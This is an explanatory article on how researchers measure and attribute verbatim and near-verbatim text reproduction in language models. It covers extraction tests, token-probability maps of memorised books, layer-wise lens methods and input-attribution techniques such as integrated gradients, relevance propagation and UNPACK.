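# Attribution methods for explaining verbatim and near-verbatim reproduction in language models

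## What has to be explained when a model reproduces text?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt (whatever a user types in), it computes which words are likely to come next and builds its output one small piece at a time. Most of the output is newly worded, but sometimes it matches an existing text word for word, or nearly so. That text may be in the prompt or in the training data, the very large collection of documents used to set the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Attribution methods are techniques for tracing such an output back to the words in the prompt, parts of the network, or training documents that produced it.

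When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached a 127-page exhibit of articles that the company's GPT-4 model had reproduced at length, according to a Stanford AI Lab post on memorisation. How much a model can reproduce varies greatly with the model and the text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books and found that most of the models do not memorise most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, and it produced a near-perfect copy of the whole book when given only the opening few words.

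### How a model produces the next word

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Llama 1, an earlier Meta model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(v) = exp(y_v) / Σ_u exp(y_u)

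Here y_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore about 7.4 times as probable.

A separate rule, the decoding scheme, picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. It is often modified by a temperature, a constant that divides all the logits before the draw; a value below 1 favours the leading tokens more strongly. Another common modification, top-k sampling, discards all but the k highest-scoring tokens. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation runs again.

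The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly with length, so fifty tokens at 90% each give about 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that a 50-token passage can reach even 0.1% only if at most nine of its tokens have a probability of one half or less. The other 41 or more must each have a probability above one half, which makes them the model's first choice. Ordinary prose seldom meets this condition unless the model has stored something about the passage. Lists and legal boilerplate meet it more easily because their wording is easy to guess.

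Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token position carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer adds to it through attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into logits. Apart from a rescaling step, the logit of "money" is a sum of contributions from all the heads and MLPs, so a researcher can ask how much each one contributed directly. An early head also has an indirect effect, because its output changes what later layers compute.

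### One sentence, three cases

A sentence near the end of F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* (1925), now in the public domain, is a convenient example: "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy—they smashed up things and creatures and ..." A model can produce this sentence in quite different ways.

In the copied case, the prompt contains the whole sentence and a request to repeat it. A capable model will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave such requests to OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, using 3,000 sequences from that data and 3,000 from outside it. The success rates were equal. A correct repetition is therefore no evidence either way about whether the weights hold the sentence. With a line this famous, the model could be copying from the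 prompt, recalling from its weights, or both. Copying is largely done by induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and promote what followed it.

In the recalled case, the prompt stops at "retreated" and the model supplies the rest. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study of books uses this split, with 25 tokens of prompt and 32 tokens to be recalled. Llama 1 30B, sampling from its top 40 tokens, gives the exact ending a probability of 35.2%, or about 97% per token, so it should produce that ending in fewer than three attempts on average. The study prints three sampled completions, of which one is exact and two depart from Fitzgerald's wording in places.

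The reworded case is harder to define. A model asked for the thought behind the line might write that Tom and Daisy wrecked whatever they touched, hid behind their wealth and left the repairs to others. This answer repeats Fitzgerald's content with few of his word sequences.

Verbatim reproduction is output that matches an existing text token for token over a stated length. Near-verbatim reproduction is output within a stated small edit distance of an existing text. This is usually the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. A completion that leaves out only "vast" is one deletion away. A paraphrase keeps the content of its source but changes most of the wording, so a small edit-distance threshold will not detect it.

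The choice of distance can greatly change how a near-verbatim copy scores. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a common memorisation score that counts the positions at which output and original agree. If the output omits "vast" but is otherwise perfect, every later word moves up one place and is scored as a mismatch. Levenshtein distance avoids this problem because it counts the omission as a single edit.

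### The prefix-and-suffix test

Memorisation here means that the weights hold information about a specific training sequence, which gives that sequence unusually high probability. Extraction is getting the model to output such a sequence by prompting it. Researchers usually test for this by splitting a known training sequence into a prefix and a suffix, commonly 50 tokens each. They then prompt the model with the prefix, decode greedily, and check whether the output matches the suffix exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if some k-token text precedes it in the training data and the model, prompted with that text, produces the string under greedy decoding. In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the digits are extractable if the model outputs them when prompted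 with "My phone number is".

The 50-token prefix and 50-token suffix are conventions. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) notes earlier work with prefixes of up to 500 tokens and other work with 32 tokens on each side. Prefix length affects the result. In experiments on three models, *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that text placed before a 32-token prefix could noticeably shift the probability of the suffix, while prefixes of 64 and 128 tokens gave more stable measurements. A short prefix gives the model less information about the suffix, so the rest of the prompt has more influence.

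The standard test, greedy decoding with an exact match, also misses much of the text a model can reproduce. For one passage of *Gatsby*, the 2026 beam-search study by Cooper and colleagues lists three continuations from Llama 1 13B, with probabilities of 14.8%, 14.3% and 6.7%. The second is the exact text. Greedy decoding gives one of the others, which differs by a few edits, so the test records a failure even though the model emits the exact passage about once in seven tries. On Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the standard test found 0.61% of sequences extractable. Allowing up to five edits raised this to 1.62%, and also counting every sequence with at least a 0.1% chance of appearing raised it to at least 2.57%. Rates on articles written after the model's training stayed near zero under all these criteria, so the increases were not simply due to predictable text.

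A model can reproduce a passage word for word without having memorized it. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a passage of medical abbreviations that Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, completes verbatim although the sequence occurs only once in the training data. An earlier checkpoint, saved before the model was trained on the sequence, completed it just as well because the model had already learned the abbreviations and the pattern. Careful studies therefore compare a passage with matched controls, which are comparable texts known to be absent from the training data.

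### Recited, reconstructed or recollected

Texts pass the test for different reasons. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied every sequence in the Pile, the Pythia models' public training collection, for which the models reproduce a 32-token suffix when given the 32-token prefix. They sorted these sequences into three categories. Recitation covers sequences with at least six copies in the Pile, such as Bible verses, software licences and website boilerplate. Reconstruction covers sequences that repeat or count upwards, such as a run of numbers from 181 to 202 or a list of Turkish football seasons. Recollection covers the remaining sequences, which are neither common nor formulaic, such as a clause on child custody with two copies in the Pile.

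| Category | Smallest model (70 million parameters) | Largest model (12 billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 (88.1%) | 1,566,369 (83.7%) | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 (7.4%) | 55,114 (2.9%) | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 18,468 (4.5%) | 249,733 (13.3%) | 13.5 times |

The percentages for the largest model are calculated from the counts. Prashanth and colleagues print slightly different ones (84.6%, 4.1% and 11.3%) that do not match those counts. In both sets of figures, most reproduced text has many copies in the training data. Recollection grows fastest with model size, while reconstruction barely grows, presumably because even a small model can continue a sequence of numbers.

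Recollection is the doubtful category because it is defined as whatever the other two leave over. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) manually examined the low-frequency sequences that Pythia 6.9B appeared to have memorised. They classed 54% as templates whose variable parts the prompt usually supplies, 21% as variants of other texts in spacing, punctuation or wording, 17% as number series or repetitions, and 8% as combinations of frequent patterns. Some of these sequences were more common than an exact-string count had shown, and the model could produce others before it was trained on them. When the same researchers inserted new passages into training once each, the model could recite only about 12 tokens at best. This is strong evidence against memorisation from a single exposure, but weaker evidence against recollection as Prashanth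 and colleagues define it, which includes sequences with up to five copies. The category boundaries remain open to revision, and *Guess or Recall?* (2025) tested other groupings, including one that merges reconstruction with recollection.

The category affects whether attribution can trace a text to particular documents. The *Gatsby* sentence is almost certainly recited, since it appears in blogs, essays and personal web pages as well as in the novel. It may not have come from any single document, and Cooper and colleagues decline to say that the model can produce it because the book was in the training data. A reconstructed list may have no source document at all. It is reasonable to expect one document, or a handful, to account for the reproduction only when the text is rare.

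### Attribution to what?

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) distinguishes three things to which a researcher can attribute an output. Input attribution scores the tokens of the prompt, for example by how much each made "money" the likely next word. Component attribution scores heads, layers, neurons or other parts of the network to show where in the model the computation happened. Training data attribution scores documents by their effect on the output, for example whether the model would still have written "money" if it had never seen a particular page.

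The techniques overlap, and the most direct one is to remove something and measure the change, by deleting "Daisy" from the prompt, switching off an attention head, or retraining the model without a document. Deleting a word takes one more run of the model, but leaving out a document means training it again. Most methods for training data therefore estimate the effect from gradients (measures of how the output would shift under tiny changes to the weights) or from simpler approximate models.

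These scores are not interchangeable. In the copied case, input attribution may pick out the sentence in the prompt, which explains the output well but does not show whether the weights also store that sentence. In the recalled case, the same method may pick out "careless" and "Daisy". Those words cue the passage, but the remaining 32 tokens are not in the prompt.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the term "attribution" overloaded and distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which finds what caused it. Searching the training data for the *Gatsby* sentence is text matching. A match shows that the sentence was there to learn from, but not that it caused the output. Other research uses "attribution" to mean identifying which model or person wrote a text, which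 is a separate problem with its own methods.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws a further distinction that applies to every kind of explanation, between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. A chatbot asked why it wrote "back into their money" may reply that it was quoting Fitzgerald. The reply is plausible, and the words are indeed Fitzgerald's, but the model could generate it from general knowledge of the novel, without any access to the computation that chose those words. The 2020 paper argues that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because people will act on it. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two qualities in models' explanations of their own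 answers, though the sample was small and another language model judged plausibility. Such a correlation doesn't establish that any particular explanation is faithful. To test one, a researcher has to change the cause it names and see whether the output changes too.

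## What do word-by-word probabilities show?

The most direct evidence about a reproduced passage is the token probabilities the model computes while generating it. Anyone who can run the model can record them. They show how likely each word was, which other words were close in probability, and how likely the whole passage was.

### Colouring the tokens

The usual display prints the text and colours each token by its probability, its rank or the entropy at that position. Rank is the token's place in the vocabulary when the most probable token comes first. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability before a token is picked:

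H = −Σ_v P(v) log₂ P(v)

It is zero bits when a single token has all the probability and one bit when two tokens share it equally.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) introduced an early tool of this kind. By default, it colours a word green if it ranks in the model's top 10 predictions, yellow if it ranks in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple below that. Hovering over a word shows the five most probable words for that position. Its purpose was to detect machine-written text, on the assumption that text generators mostly pick high-ranking words. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, ranked the words, those outside the top 100 appeared about 2.4 times as often in human writing as in generated text. In a test with 35 students, the colours raised their accuracy at detecting generated text from 54% to 72%.

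GLTR's public version scored every text with GPT-2 or another small model, regardless of which system had written it. That is reasonable for detection, but explaining a reproduced passage requires the probabilities from the model that produced it, computed with the same prompt. GLTR's rank bands are also too coarse for this purpose, because they color a top-ranked token green whether its probability is 20% or 99%. Over fifty tokens, that difference determines whether an exact copy is likely.

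Entropy can help explain why near-verbatim text departs from the original. Suppose a sampled copy of the *Gatsby* sentence skips "vast". If the entropy at that point was low and the chosen word had a low probability, the model gave another word most of the probability, but random sampling didn't select it. High entropy would instead mean that the probability was spread over many words, with no strongly favoured continuation.

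Token probabilities can reveal a memorized passage even when the model's output doesn't reproduce it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* examines Pythia 12B's predictions for a 50-token ending. Given the correct preceding text, the model ranks the correct token first at every position except the 37th, where it ranks second. Greedy decoding therefore picks the wrong 37th token and then diverges from the original, but sampling from the top 40 tokens produces the exact ending 16.2% of the time.

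### From tokens to a passage

Because token probabilities multiply, small differences per token become large ones over a passage. A fifty-token passage has a probability of about 0.61 if each token has a probability of 0.99, but about 0.005 if each has a probability of 0.9, even though the two passages might look almost the same on a heat map.

One uncertain token can greatly reduce the probability of a whole passage. If 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.5, the passage has a probability of about 0.31. If the uncertain token's probability is 0.1 instead, the passage's probability falls to about 0.06, and at 0.01 it falls to about 0.006. The average token probability in that last passage is still 0.97, but fifty tokens with a probability of 0.97 each would give the passage a probability of about 0.22. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether the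 model can produce the exact text.

Llama 1 30B's 35.2% chance of completing the *Gatsby* sentence is consistent with 32 tokens at about 97% each, or with 31 tokens at 99% and one at 48%. In the second case, only one token would be substantially uncertain. Telling the two cases apart requires the probability of each token.

A researcher can compute a passage's probability without generating it, by feeding the known text through the model once, reading the probability of the actual next token at every position, and adding the logarithms. The decoding scheme affects the result. For instance, top-40 sampling slightly raises the probability of the tokens it keeps, but a passage with even one token outside the top 40 gets a probability of zero.

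Probabilistic extraction turns this figure into a number of attempts. If p_z is the probability of the exact ending in one attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p_z)^n. A passage counts as (n, p)-discoverably extractable when that chance is at least p, which requires

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For the 16.2% passage, 14 attempts are enough for a 90% chance of seeing the exact text. A passage with a probability of 0.1% needs about 2,300 attempts. *Measuring memorization* checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with it.

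The study then applied the measure to 10,000 emails from the Enron company, which are part of the Pile. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the endings with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. Sampling with enough attempts raised these rates to 9.04% and 16.07%. Pythia 1B reproduced more endings than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under sampling, whatever the number of attempts. The greedy rate can also overstate extraction. If extraction means at least an even chance of success, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 attempts per email for sampling to match the greedy rate.

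### Maps of whole books

Cooper and colleagues ran this calculation along the full length of 200 books. They take a 100-token window from the start of a book, use the first 50 tokens as the prompt, and compute the probability of the other 50. They then move the window forward ten characters and repeat. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 windows. They overlap the windows because outsiders seldom know where the developers cut a book into training sequences, and a window that starts in the wrong place could miss memorised text.

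A window counts as extracted if its ending has a probability of at least 0.1%, a threshold that the researchers checked on books the models had not seen. The threshold corresponds to a geometric average of about 87% per token. The heat map colours each character of the book by the highest probability of any ending that includes it. Extraction coverage is the share of the book's characters inside at least one ending above a chosen probability. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

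| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

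All three models were trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both novels. Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate for random passages from that collection is about 0.6%, so an average over the training data can hide a book the model has memorized almost entirely. Most of the 200 books have coverage below 2%, even at the 0.1% threshold.

Every window in these maps begins with 50 tokens of the real book, so a fully coloured map means that the model can supply the text in short pieces, each after a correct prompt. Producing it in one run, as Llama 3.1 70B did with Harry Potter, is harder. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rises from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, so a pale region may contain text that the model can reproduce from a longer prompt.

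A coloured region also does not identify the copy from which the model learned the text. Cooper and colleagues mapped Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* with Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and four small regions were still coloured. They contain widely repeated quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Phi 4 very probably learned these quotations from other sources.

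### Reading a prediction from each layer

Heat maps and book maps use only the model's final probabilities. Another group of methods looks at how a prediction forms on the way through the network. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and converts it into logits as if that layer were the last:

logits_ℓ = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is the rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix the model normally applies at the end. The softmax then gives a provisional probability for every token. This can work because each layer adds an update to the same stream, so even before the last layer, the running total often resembles the final prediction.

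Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it systematically favoured some words over others, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of a very small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

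Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ translate the layer's representation into the form that the final layer uses. Training adjusts them, but not the model, so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. The corrected predictions were less biased and closer to the final ones. Because a trained probe can pick up signals that the model ignores, a good match does not prove that the model relies on the same information. Belrose and colleagues therefore removed the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens, and found that removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

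Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, used the uncorrected method to study recall. They wanted phrases with only one possible last word, which a model could not predict from general knowledge of English, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". They discarded idioms of fewer than four words, and those whose last word was predictable from part of the phrase or close in meaning to another word in it, which left 814 idioms. GPT-2 medium completed 364 correctly, and these formed the memorised group. The comparison groups were the idioms it got wrong and short extracts from Wikipedia.

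Recalled words went through two phases, which Haviv and colleagues call candidate promotion and confidence boosting. In the first, in the lower layers, the word rose from a rank in the thousands almost to the top, while its probability stayed close to zero. In GPT-2 large this phase lasted until layer 20, when the probability was still below 0.1. The probability then rose steeply, averaging more than 0.6 by the last layer, compared with about 0.2 for the comparison groups. The two phases were much less distinct in those groups.

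An intervention supported the idea that the lower layers retrieve memorised words. On 100 memorised idioms, the researchers switched off most of the MLP contributions in up to three neighbouring layers of GPT-2 medium at a time. Doing this in the first layer changed every prediction. The effect fell sharply over the first ten layers, and in the upper layers it rarely changed the predicted word, though it lowered that word's probability.

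The contrast in final probability is weaker evidence, because the memorised group consists of idioms that the model completed correctly, and that selection produces some of the gap. The same caution applies to the larger logit margins on memorised text in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), which compares that text with sequences that the model failed to complete exactly. Idioms are also short and extremely common, so the two phases may not occur when the model reproduces a long passage that it saw a few times.

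Later work has narrowed the finding. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) applied the logit lens to memorised and unmemorised sequences in several models and found a late burst of probability in both. The burst therefore looks like an ordinary part of producing a word. In the later layers, however, memorised tokens often had a probability more than 0.5 higher than unmemorised ones, and they became highly predictable well before the last layer.

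*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses such trajectories for a different problem, detecting whether a model has already seen a mathematics question meant to test it. The method tracks the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9, and their entropy, from layer to layer at the start of the answer, and a small neural network classifies the resulting curves. Questions that the model could complete word for word from a partial statement counted as contaminated, and questions from newer sources as clean. On contaminated questions, the model tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers than on clean ones.

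With Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, the detector flagged 95.6% of the contaminated questions and 5.6% of the clean ones. It still flagged 63.1% of the contaminated questions after they were reworded, while a test based on exact completion found 16.7%. After translation into French, the detector flagged only 20.0%. These figures may partly reflect differences between the older and newer question sets, so He and colleagues also trained a model on questions that the detector had classed almost entirely as clean. As training strength increased, the share flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%. This is better evidence that exposure changes the trajectory, but by then the model could complete 78.5% of the questions word for word, so the detector was missing many questions that the model had plainly learned.

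### High probability without a memorised source

A high probability means that the preceding text largely determined the next word. The cause may be a memorised passage, a stock phrase, a template or a repetition of the prompt. Colouring words by their probability does not distinguish these causes.

Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, measured how often text to which a model gives high probability has an exact match in its training data. They had Pythia 6.9B continue short extracts from Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics. They then took every six-token run in the output in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9. Of the 4,701 runs, 1,909 (41%) occurred in the Pile, Pythia's training data. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs, where long drug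 names and standard biomedical phrases are common. About 21% of the runs repeated part of the prompt.

The exact percentage is uncertain. The search index split text into tokens differently from Pythia, so it may have missed some matches, while prompts taken from the Pile will have added others. The probabilities were also calculated at a temperature of 0.7, so in a choice between two tokens, 0.9 corresponds to about 0.82 at a temperature of 1. Even so, much of this text was probably newly composed. One run with no match, "the exchanged keys are computationally indistinguishable from", is standard phrasing in cryptography.

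A match in the training data does not prove memorization either. Wuhrmann and colleagues label a run "memorization" if it has between one and four matches, but one of their examples is "alcohol, sugar, water, and", which a model could easily write without having stored any particular document. Runs with fifty or more matches include legal disclaimers, licence terms and web page code. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) gives a similar example from ChatGPT, the ten-token phrase "I mean, it was dark, but". The phrase occurs in the training data that the study searched, but the paper says it is unlikely that ChatGPT wrote it for that reason.

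Longer passages rule out many such coincidences, but the model can still copy a long passage from the prompt. A heat map of the *Gatsby* sentence would look much the same whether the model copied it from the prompt or recalled it from its training data.

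## Which words in the prompt led to the copied words?

Some input attribution methods score the prompt's tokens by deleting words and running the model again. Others estimate each token's effect from the calculations inside the model.

All of these methods explain one number at a time, usually the logit or log probability of a chosen token. For a passage, that number is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. The model computes each of these from both the prompt and the earlier words of the passage, so a display that scores only the prompt leaves out part of the input. Halfway through the *Gatsby* sentence, for example, the model has already written "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy", and these words may affect the next token more than anything in the prompt does.

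### Deleting one part at a time

A deletion score is the resulting change in the output:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without part i)

Here x is the input, part i is a word or a sentence, and f is the number to explain. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this "leave-one-out" score as the reference that faster methods should approximate. The score depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. But scoring every token in a 2,000-token prompt takes 2,000 extra runs, so researchers often delete whole sentences instead.

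Deleting a word can also make the text ungrammatical. Removing "careless" from "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy" leaves a grammatical sentence, but removing "were" does not, and the model's output may then change because of the broken grammar as well as the missing word. Setting the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it at the input) to zero keeps every other word in its place, but gives the model an input that corresponds to no word.

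### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient shows how much the output would change under a tiny change to each number in an embedding. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all tokens. Gradient times input multiplies each token's gradient by its embedding and adds up the results:

score(i) = ∇f(x)ᵢ · xᵢ

This equals the effect of setting the embedding to zero if f is linear, but the two can differ greatly if f is curved. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

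If a researcher explains a memorised token's probability instead of its logit, the scores for every word in the prompt shrink as the model nears certainty. The gradient of a probability P with respect to the token's own logit is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but about 0.01 at 99%. Comparing the scores for a nearly certain word with those for a less certain word would therefore be misleading.

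Integrated gradients avoids flat regions by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input, the baseline, to the real one:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output to explain, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average of 0.5, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives the full change of 1 in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding as the baseline.

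The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, but this doesn't determine how the total is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller along the whole path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order in which the inputs could be added, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Later proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, however, that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

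### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output's logit and works backward to the prompt, dividing the logit at each layer among the parts of the network that produced it. Each part's share is called its relevance, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 5 and a value of 10, with 7 coming from one input and 3 from another, the inputs receive relevances of 3.5 and 1.5.

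This rule does not handle some transformer operations well, so *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds rules for them. An attention head multiplies attention weights, which set how much each position contributes, by values, which hold the information from each position. AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between the weights and the values. It treats the softmax inside the head as approximately linear, with a constant term that absorbs some of the relevance, and passes relevance through the rescaling steps unchanged. The calculation takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

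To compare methods, Achtibat and colleagues replaced the input tokens with a neutral value, once starting from the highest-scoring token and once from the lowest. If the scores are good, the prediction should degrade quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table gives the area between the two resulting curves for Llama 2 7B predicting the next word of Wikipedia text.

| Method | Area (higher is better) |
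|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 10.93 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP, an earlier relevance method | 7.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 |
| Random scores | −0.07 |
| Attention rollout | −3.49 |

Other methods do better in some tests. You et al. compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with leave-one-out on BERT, an older Google model, in two text classification tasks, and found that CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out more closely. They also showed that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a network carries out a calculation. For example, if a network computes the product of 2, 3 and 4 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, equal splitting gives them relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

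*Revisiting LRP* points out another gap in earlier relevance methods for transformers. They ignore positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence, so they lose the relevance that should be assigned to position. This could matter for copying, because the model has to find the word that came directly after an earlier match.

### UNPACK

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) extends the backward approach with UNPACK, which scores the prompt tokens and lists the routes through the network that connect them to the output. UNPACK needs one ordinary forward pass and no gradients. It first computes how much each attention head and MLP added to the target logit. It then divides each component's credit among the earlier components that supplied its input, and repeats this until the credit reaches the token embeddings.

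Within an attention head, credit can pass through the query at the current position, the key at an earlier position that is matched against that query, or the value at that earlier position. Each route is positive or negative, depending on whether it raises or lowers the logit, and a token's score is the sum of the routes that end at it.

Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". In tests on GPT-2 small with 100 such prompts, the best of six versions gave the correct name more credit than any other token 97% of the time. Versions that followed only the key channel did so between 1% and 21% of the time.

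The correct name is already in the prompt, so this result could simply reflect copying. Chen and colleagues also explained the model's preference for "Bob" over "Alice" and compared the two mentions of "Bob". Earlier research showed that GPT-2 small uses the second mention to detect the repetition and suppress the name. UNPACK's scores fit that account. The first mention received 22.2% of the positive credit, and the second received 7.3%. In control prompts without a repeated name, a name in the second position received 23.9% when the researchers explained that name's logit. The first mention also received more credit than the second in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

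UNPACK also recovered three known connections between groups of heads in more than 95% of cases, but only when the researchers looked in the channel where they expected each connection. Without that restriction, parts of the network that lie on many routes tend to rank higher. All the tests used this one task, so UNPACK's accuracy on a copied passage is unknown.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence

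The model already computes attention weights, and they are easy to draw as lines between words. A weight measures how much a head attends to a position, but not what information is there or how it affects the output. A large weight has little effect if the value vector at that position is small or irrelevant to the output.

This happens routinely with the token that marks the start of the text, where many heads put attention they don't otherwise use. In the heads that supply the name in the "Alice" task, Chen and colleagues compared the direction of each value with the direction of the head's output, on a scale where 1 means identical. The correct name scored 0.93 and the start marker 0.08.

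Attention weights are also the same whichever output token a researcher wants to explain, and they leave out the MLPs. Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights together across layers, has the same problems and did worse than random scores in the table above. Attention is also more reliable for some models than for others. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) added up the attention on each sentence of a context and found that the totals were nearly as good as their own method for Llama 3 8B but poor for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

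### Why this word and not another

The question "Why did the model write 'money'?" has several correct answers at once. The word before it, "their", calls for a noun, and the subject is rich people. Neither fact explains why the model used Fitzgerald's word. Contrastive attribution asks instead why the model wrote "money" and not a named alternative, the foil, such as "wealth". It applies any of the earlier methods to the difference between two logits:

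f(x) = y_money − y_wealth

Because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, this difference is the logarithm of P(money)/P(wealth). Words that raise both logits equally drop out.

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) use the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". Asking why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", and asking why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking" highlights "stop".

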